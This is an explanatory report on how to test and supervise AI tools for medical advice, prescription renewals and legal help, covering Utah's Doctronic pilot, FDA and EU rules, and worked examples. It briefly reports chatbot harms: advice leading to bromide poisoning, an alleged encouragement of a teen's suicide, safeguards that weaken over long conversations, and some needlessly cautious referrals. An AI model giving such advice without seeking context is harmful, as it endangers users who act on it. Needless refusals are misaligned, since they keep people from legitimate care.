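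The evidence offered before launch came from a company study of urgent-care telehealth cases, not renewals. In that study, described by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic's system reached the same diagnosis as clinicians four times out of five and chose a matching treatment plan in 99% of cases. Urgent care requires working out a new complaint, while a renewal mainly requires checking whether anything has changed since a doctor chose the drug, such as a pregnancy, a new medicine or a worrying blood test. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the system can detect such changes.

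The first results on renewals themselves came out in May. Converted to 100 typical requests, they look like this:

| System's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | about 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, but the second approved | about 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved | about 2 |
| Don't renew, send to a doctor | Doctor agreed | about 19 |
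| Don't renew, send to a doctor | Doctor thought this too cautious | about 9 |

These results are encouraging, and the system's caution is the right sort of mistake for an early test. But the most favorable figure, 97%, is the share of the system's renewal recommendations that at least one doctor found appropriate. The first doctor alone approved 91%. Second doctors reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so their review could only raise the figure. If they had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83%. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

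Doctors may also agree with the system because both lack the same information, since the doctors judged each case on what the system had collected. Suppose a patient takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, and a recent test at another clinic found a dangerously high potassium level, which the drug can make worse. If he doesn't mention the test, the system and both doctors may wrongly approve the renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. It compares the advantages of access with the information clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions, which is reasonable because many of them don't see the full record either.

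About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and the doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. But a doctor had authorized every prescription, so the absence of incidents is evidence about the system and the doctor together. Even if 250 patients had received prescriptions without a doctor's review and none had been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three.

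Later phases will depend more on people reporting problems. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly figures on approvals, denials and agreement with physicians, which is much better than most consumer products provide. It also requires Doctronic to report any harm from a renewal that it learns of, but a patient who faints from low blood pressure may never connect the fall with a refill she got two months earlier.

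The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it, and called for the program's suspension. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the board worries about automatically renewing drugs with side effects and interactions, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program is a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase, but in the second, about nine in ten renewals will go out without that review.

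Waiting can also harm patients. Doctronic argues that many patients stop taking their medicine partly because renewals are a nuisance, and missing a blood pressure drug can do more harm than taking one whose renewal was imperfectly checked. At three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. Testing the argument would require comparing how many patients run out of medicine with and without the service.

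Utah has since gone further. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. How much the pilots add to the evidence will depend on whether independent doctors review a known number of cases and publish the errors.

### Health and legal chatbots for the public

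Companies released consumer chatbots without an initial period in which doctors or lawyers reviewed every answer. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is intended to support medical care, not to provide diagnosis or treatment, but people can still ask it whether to go to the hospital. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and that about seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. Advice to "check with your doctor" is a weaker safeguard at those times. If one in a million of these daily users were seriously harmed, that would be about 40 people a day, few of whom would appear in any published record.

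*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes one of the best-documented harms involving a chatbot. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in the hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't confirm what advice he had received. When they asked an old version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the response included bromide, which would be reasonable if the question were about cleaning products, but it did not include a question about why they wanted to know.

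If the man got a similar answer, the causes were missing information, a reply that didn't request it, and the lack of any check before he acted. An exam benchmark would have missed this problem, since a model can correctly answer that bromide is toxic and still fail to request missing information. HealthBench could have caught it because some of its conversations test whether a model seeks missing context. The diagnosis is a medical finding, but the link to ChatGPT rests largely on the patient's account.

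In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of conversation. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both statements could be true, and neither is a court finding about the cause of his death. Also in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A benchmark that scores single replies to short exchanges can't detect that weakness, however many exchanges it includes.

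The US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of claiming that its product performed as well as a human lawyer without ever testing whether it did. The company agreed to pay $193,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement doesn't establish that customers got bad advice.

Benefits are harder to document. In 2025, NBC News reported on a tenant in Long Beach, California, who lost her eviction case before a jury, then used ChatGPT and Perplexity to appeal without a lawyer. She won and avoided tens of thousands of dollars in penalties and back rent. One case can't show whether she would have won without the chatbots, or how many other tenants used them and lost appeals that looked just as strong.

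A chatbot can also harm someone's case even if it answers every question correctly. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports a ruling by a federal court in New York that conversations with chatbots lack privilege, the protection that usually keeps a client's discussions with a lawyer from the other side. A tenant who tells a chatbot that she ignored her landlord's first notice might later have to hand over that conversation.

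## Deciding how much human review a use needs

Having a qualified person check every answer is the usual safeguard for an AI tool that nobody has shown to be safe by itself. Checking costs time and misses some errors, and no company could do it for a chatbot that answers millions of people a day. A hospital, law firm or company can work out how much checking a particular use needs in seven steps:

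1. Define the task and who could be hurt.
2. Set the highest acceptable rate of severe errors before seeing any results.
3. Choose what to compare the tool with.
4. Test it on local cases.
5. Run it silently beside current practice.
6. Pilot it with a qualified person checking every output.
7. Widen its use gradually, with monitoring and a rule for stopping.

Some uses should stay at the sixth step for good.

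### Defining the task

"AI for prescriptions" is too broad to test. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose sorting each pair of a task and an action into one of five levels. Here they are with examples for a blood-pressure drug:

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Lists the drug's side effects |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggests that the doctor renew it |
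| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the renewal, which a doctor approves before it goes out |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Renews it within fixed limits, with no doctor approving that renewal |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts the dose over several months |

A hospital could run the same product at A3 for one drug and at A1 for another. The levels mostly describe what software may do in a clinic, so they fit advice to the public less well. A chatbot that tells a man his chest pain is probably a pulled muscle takes no action, but nobody qualified checks the answer before he acts on it.

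The definition should also list the people for whom an ordinary answer is dangerous, such as a patient who has become pregnant since her last visit or a tenant who misreads a notice in her second language. Otherwise the test cases may leave them out.

### How many errors get past the reviewers

Suppose a medical advice service handles 50,000 consultations a day and 0.2% of its answers contain a severe error. That is 100 severe errors a day. If reviewers check every answer and catch 80% of the severe errors, 20 get through. For N consultations, an error rate p and a catch rate c:

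errors that get through = N × p × (1 − c)

At two minutes per answer, this review takes about 1,670 hours a day, or more than 200 full-time reviewers. Each would read 240 answers a day and meet a severe error about once every two days. It is hard to stay alert for something that rare, so the 80% may not last:

| Situation | Severe errors that reach people each day |
|---|---|
| No review | 100 |
| Reviewers catch 80% | 20 |
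| Reviewers tire and catch 50% | 50 |
| Reviewers catch 80% but turn 0.05% of the good answers into severe errors | 45 |
| A better model halves the error rate, and reviewers relax and catch 60% | 20 |

In the last row, the better model produces no benefit because the reviewers trust it more. If reviewers introduce errors into more than about 0.16% of the good answers, they add more errors than the 80 they catch, and review does more harm than good.

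A service can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to their queue and removing any missed ones before they reach a patient. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 72% to 88%.

The same formula gives the highest acceptable error rate. Suppose at most five severe errors a day are acceptable. If reviewers catch 80% of the model's severe errors, the model's own rate can be as high as 0.05%, compared with 0.01% without review. By the rule of three, showing that the model meets the 0.05% limit takes about 6,000 cases without a severe error, and showing that it meets the 0.01% limit takes 30,000. Review therefore cuts the testing to a fifth, provided the reviewers do catch 80%.

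The service has to choose its limit before testing, because a team that has already seen a rate of 0.08% will find reasons why 0.1% is fine. (A severe error is also not yet an injury. If people act on half of the bad answers and a fifth of those people come to harm, 20 errors injure two people.)

### Choosing the comparison

Whether 100 severe errors a day is too many depends on what would happen to the same 50,000 people without the tool. These rates are invented:

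| Without the tool, they would | Severe error rate | Errors per day | The tool without review (100 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a doctor | 0.1% | 50 | Worse |
| Call the existing nurse line | 0.3% | 150 | Better |
| Get no help | 2% | 1,000 | Much better |

Real users include both people who would otherwise get no help and people who would otherwise see a doctor. With 40,000 in the first group and 10,000 in the second, the tool would cut severe errors from 810 a day to 100, but errors in the second group would double from 10 to 20. The service could avoid this increase by asking users at the start whether they can see a doctor soon, and encouraging those who can to go.

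The buyer should choose what the tool is compared with, because a vendor has a reason to pick the weakest comparison. If the tool replaces part of a clinic's or firm's work, the right comparison is usually current practice. Comparing it with no help at all is right only for people who would have none without it, and the buyer should ask them whether that is the case.

Judging whether a low score is a failure also requires knowing what a person would score. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each. The models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, while physicians who wrote answers to 285 of the cases met only 34%. This doesn't prove that the models were better, because GPT-5.1 graded the models' answers while other physicians graded the physicians' answers, and a busy doctor leaves out things that a model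 spells out.

Zheng and colleagues used the physicians' average to set a threshold of ten criteria, and warn that their metric is "not a clinical deployment pass/fail rule". All the criteria count equally, so an answer could pass while missing the one about a drug allergy.

### Testing in stages

The remaining steps expose people to the tool a little at a time. Each one should produce the evidence that permits the next:

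| Step | What happens | What permits the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Local cases | The tool answers several hundred past cases from the buyer's own files, including rare dangerous ones | Few or no severe errors, and an explanation for each one |
| Silent running | The tool answers live cases, but staff and patients don't see the answers | A severe-error rate that would stay within the limit after review |
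| Pilot with review | A qualified person checks every output before anyone acts on it | A measured catch rate, and results at least as good as the comparison |
| Wider use | Reviewers check a random sample and all the cases marked as risky | Monitoring that keeps finding a rate within the limit |

A benchmark score helps a buyer decide which tools to put through the first of these steps. It can't justify skipping any of them, because the benchmark didn't test the tool with the buyer's own records, staff or clients.

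A clinic with 200 cases a day would collect 6,000 in a month of silent running. If the tool and the clinicians disagree on 10%, experts need to grade only those 600 cases, plus a random sample of the rest in case both were wrong. Silent running is less useful for a tool that has to ask patients questions, because it can't interact with them during the run. That kind of tool needs testing with actors or volunteers before the pilot.

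The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has suggested a similar sequence. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that prepares applications to the agency, lists five ways to confirm how a product performs: tests on past patients' data, silent running, tests with trained actors, clinicians' judgments of real cases, and a prospective study. Not every product would need a prospective study. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the agency for examples of when silent running would be enough, which would also help buyers.

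The rule for pausing a service should specify a number of severe errors. Suppose a service has a limit of 0.05% for severe errors and checks a random 5,000 of its 50,000 daily answers. If its error rate is at the limit, the checkers will find an average of 2.5 severe errors a day, and a rule to pause at eight or more will stop the service by chance once or twice a year. If the error rate rises to 0.2%, they will find an average of ten a day, and the probability that the service pauses on the first day is about 78%.

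A small clinic checks too few answers to notice quickly that severe errors have become more common. If it checks 20 answers a day, it will find a severe error about every 100 working days when the error rate is at the limit, and about every 25 when the rate is four times the limit, so it would take months to notice the change. Small users need the vendor to pool results from many sites.

Liu and Liu suggest downgrading an action when the conditions that justified it fail, so pausing doesn't require switching the tool off. For example, a system at A3 could go back to A2 after a model update until someone has repeated the local tests.

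Hospitals and vendors disagree about who is responsible for these checks. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want developers held responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That is reasonable for the model itself, but a vendor can't know that one hospital's allergy records are out of date. A contract should therefore assign each check to whoever can do it.

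### What the rules require in late 2026

No US or EU rule sets a benchmark score that makes a medical or legal tool acceptable for unsupervised use.

US law doesn't treat decision-support software as a medical device if it meets four conditions, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains. The software can't analyze medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and give its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for them instead of relying primarily on the software. A doctor's lookup tool can meet all four conditions, in which case its maker doesn't need FDA authorization or benchmark results.

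The FDA loosened this a little in its January 2026 guidance, which says the agency won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Software for time-critical decisions still doesn't qualify, because a doctor may not have time to review the reasons. The exemption requires that doctors be able to check the reasons, but it doesn't cover how often they do, which the arithmetic above depends on.

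Software for patients can't meet the third condition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says the agency's existing policies still apply to patient software that counts as a device. Covington points out that the guidance doesn't cover health chatbots or AI-generated prescription renewals, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview.

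The agency has published ideas but no policy for software that directs or takes action. Its discussion paper of August 2026 ranks software by how independently it acts and by the consequences of a wrong output. According to Innolitics, software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain ranks high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the ranking.

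Under these proposals, benchmark scores would count as evidence on certain conditions. The test would have to cover the finished product, not the model inside it, so OpenAI's HealthBench results for GPT-6 Astra wouldn't be enough for a clinic's app built on Astra. The developer would set the pass marks beforehand, and the graders would be independent of the makers of both the product and the model. Clinical confirmation would follow. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper doesn't discuss how developers should derive the pass marks.

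FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that it sets no expectations for evidence. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

The FDA has cleared UpDoc, an app that gives people with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions by voice or text. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* reports that UpDoc's maker calls it the first FDA-cleared software with a language model that talks to patients. (A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA hadn't yet authorized any generative AI device, so the agency apparently doesn't count UpDoc as one.) The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose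 from a plan set by the patient's own clinician. Because the model can't choose the dose, UpDoc needed less evidence about the model. The FDA based the clearance on usability studies, software documentation and similarity to an older product, and its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable".

In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by an outside body under the Medical Device Regulation. Its maker has to provide clinical evidence, which a benchmark can't replace, though it can support the technical part of the application. The EU AI Act adds duties for AI in such devices, including declared levels of accuracy and oversight by people who know the danger of relying on it too much. It also requires the European Commission to encourage better benchmarks. The duties for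 AI in medical devices don't apply yet. The Act set a start date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed moving it to August 2028. The Act also treats AI that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include chatbots that advise tenants.

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, how much a US lawyer should check an AI tool's work depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts doesn't necessarily have to read every contract herself if she has already checked the tool's summaries on a smaller set and found them accurate. A firm's own test can therefore justify less review. A LegalBench score isn't such a test, though it can help a lawyer understand what the tool is good at. The opinion is advisory, because each state sets its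 own rules for lawyers.

State rules on the unauthorized practice of law restrict who can give legal advice. Definitions vary, but explaining how eviction works is usually allowed, while telling a particular tenant what to file and when may not be. A high benchmark score is no defense, because the rules are about having a license. Texas exempts software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, regardless of how accurate the software is.

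### Whether unsupervised use should wait for proof

A doctor who misremembers a dose endangers her own patients until a pharmacist or colleague notices, but a chatbot that makes the same mistake gives the wrong answer to everyone who asks that day. This difference in reach is the best reason to require a prospective study, which follows real users from the start, before anyone uses a tool without review.

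Correlated errors can be far more dangerous than independent errors with the same average. Suppose a service with 50,000 daily consultations makes no severe errors on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day a faulty update makes 20% of its answers severely wrong. It averages 100 severe errors a day. A service with the same average but independent errors would nearly always have between 80 and 120 a day, while this one would have 10,000 in a single day. Asking a second chatbot may not help, since Wind and colleagues found that many models make the same dangerous mistakes.

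*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* reports that only 5% of 761 evaluation studies used real patient data, and concludes that autonomous deployment isn't currently justifiable. That conclusion is now dated. The lack of real patient data supports it better than the low scores on practice-like benchmarks that the review also cites, because those scores are no better than high exam scores at showing what happens to patients.

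Correlated errors are a real danger, but a large trial only partly guards against them. A trial can find a flaw that was there from the beginning, such as using the American dose of a stroke drug in Japan, but not one introduced by a later update. Releasing each update to 1% of users first would work better. In the example above, the faulty update would then cause 100 severe errors among 500 consultations, and checking a tenth of those consultations would reveal about ten of the errors. Shared errors are also easier to fix, because one correction reaches everyone.

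People who argue against waiting point first to those who have no doctor or lawyer. With the invented numbers above, the tool prevents 710 severe errors a day, so a year's delay would allow about 260,000 of them. A trial in the Kenyan clinics would have needed about 32,000 patients to detect even a useful improvement, and by the time such a trial ends, the model it tested is out of date. Review also takes time from professionals who are already scarce. The 1,670 hours a day that reviewers spend reading answers would be enough for 5,000 twenty-minute appointments.

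The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that sending people to care they don't need is also harmful, and that a tool for patients isn't automatically riskier than one for doctors. For example, a tool that prepares questions for next week's appointment is safer than one that recommends changing a dose today. The Chamber's members include companies that develop these tools, but both points are right.

The argument depends on its assumption about what people would do without the tool. In KFF's poll, most people who had used AI for health information didn't give cost or the lack of a regular provider as a major reason, so "no help at all" is probably the wrong comparison for them. The tool also has to beat what people would do by themselves, and in the Oxford trial, people using the models chose the right action no more often than people using their usual methods. Those models are old, so a company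 could reasonably expect a better result today, but it should test whether that's true.

Three randomized studies give some support to the claim that human review makes results worse. In them, doctors using a model did worse than the model alone. But the doctors were solving the cases themselves, not checking a finished answer, and the studies measured average quality, so they don't show that severe errors are more common with a reviewer than without one. A clinic can test this for its own reviewers by planting errors in the answers they check.

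The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly supports the idea. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested this trade before but been reluctant to make it. This approach suits harms that show up quickly and that someone will report, but it works poorly for harms that patients never connect with the tool.

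Waiting for evidence that a tool works makes the most sense where users would otherwise get competent help, or where a mistake is permanent and hard to notice. Where people have no other help, a limited launch can start earlier and be used to gather that evidence. A clinic that can't offer a tool to everyone at once can choose at random who gets it first, then compare those patients with the ones still waiting.

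### Renewing a stable blood-pressure prescription

A 58-year-old woman has taken the same dose of lisinopril for two years, her blood pressure is under control, and she needs another 90-day supply. The task is to decide whether to renew the prescription unchanged or send the request to a doctor. The patients at risk are those whose situation has changed because they are pregnant, their kidneys are failing, their potassium is high, or they have started another drug that raises potassium.

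The clinic can set its limit by comparison with current practice. Suppose 1% of requests are unsafe and the clinic's staff miss a tenth of those. They then approve 10 unsafe renewals in every 10,000 requests, or 0.1%. The clinic might set a limit of half that, 0.05%.

Most of the dangers can be found in the patient's record, so ordinary software can check for them with fixed rules, as UpDoc does with doses. It would block automatic renewal if the patient is pregnant, has had no blood test in the past year, or had an abnormal potassium or kidney result on the latest test. The language model would be used only to ask about symptoms and new medicines.

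For the local test, the clinic can collect 100 past requests that doctors refused for good reasons. If the system stops all 100, the rule of three puts its miss rate at 3% at most. Since only 1% of requests are unsafe, it would wrongly approve at most 0.03% of all requests, which is within the limit. Showing this with random requests would take about 10,000 of them. Testing on past refusals works only if future unsafe requests resemble the ones doctors caught. The clinic also needs several hundred ordinary requests to see how often the system needlessly involves a doctor.

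During the silent run, staff should call a random sample of patients to ask about tests and medicines they got elsewhere, since both the system and the doctors could miss these. In the pilot, a doctor would have to approve each renewal, and staff would plant some unsafe requests among the real ones.

If the results hold up, this is a good candidate for unsupervised use. The task is narrow, a pharmacist still sees the prescription, and the clinic can call the patient if it discovers a mistake. Refused requests go to a doctor, so the patient waits longer but isn't denied her medicine. At the rate in Utah's pilot, about 28 of every 100 requests would still reach a doctor. The clinic should keep checking a tenth of the automatic renewals, and go back to approving every renewal itself if any of them breaks a fixed rule.

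### Telling a tenant when to respond to an eviction case

In California, a tenant generally has ten court days to respond after a process server hands her the court papers for an eviction. If that happens on Thursday, November 12, 2026, her response is due on Monday, November 30, because weekends, Thanksgiving and the day after Thanksgiving don't count.

A model can calculate correctly and still give the wrong deadline. If she left the envelope unopened until Monday and says she got the papers then, the answer will be December 2. By then the landlord may have asked the court to rule against her for failing to respond. A deadline that is too early can be just as harmful. Until 2025 the limit was five court days, and a model that uses the old rule would give November 19. If she asks on November 20, the answer will be that she is too late, and she may give up with ten days left.

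These errors are worse than a bad prescription renewal because the tenant can lose her home, the errors are hard to reverse, and nobody checks the AI's answer as a pharmacist checks a renewal. But few tenants facing eviction have a lawyer, and the deadline gets closer while they look for help. The AI is therefore fairly compared with the help tenants have now, such as a court leaflet or the courthouse self-help desk.

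The tool's design can remove much of the danger of missing a filing deadline. The tool should ask for photographs of the court papers and ask how and when they arrived. Ordinary software should then calculate the deadline from the court's calendar, starting from the earliest date that fits the user's answers, because filing a few days early does little harm. If the deadline seems to have passed, the tool should send the case to a person at once and never tell the user that it is too late.

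Closed court cases usually record when the tenant received the papers, so a tester can score thousands of deadline calculations with little effort. This doesn't test whether the tool can get the right date from a tenant in conversation. Testers can check that by giving volunteers realistic papers and asking some of them to act as if they had opened the envelope late.

A legal aid group is a better place for the pilot than a company selling advice, because its lawyers can check each date and take responsibility for it. Without lawyers, giving someone even a correct date may be unauthorized practice of law. The lawyers would have to reply the same day, since a slow review could make someone miss a deadline.

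If the pilot goes well and the state's rules allow it, the group could send dates directly to tenants with legible papers and more than three court days left. The lawyers would review the rest, about ten each working day if those make up 200 of 1,000 cases a month, and could spend their time on the tenants closest to losing their homes. If the group can't serve everyone at first, it can choose tenants at random and use court records to check whether they respond on time more often than tenants who had only the leaflet.
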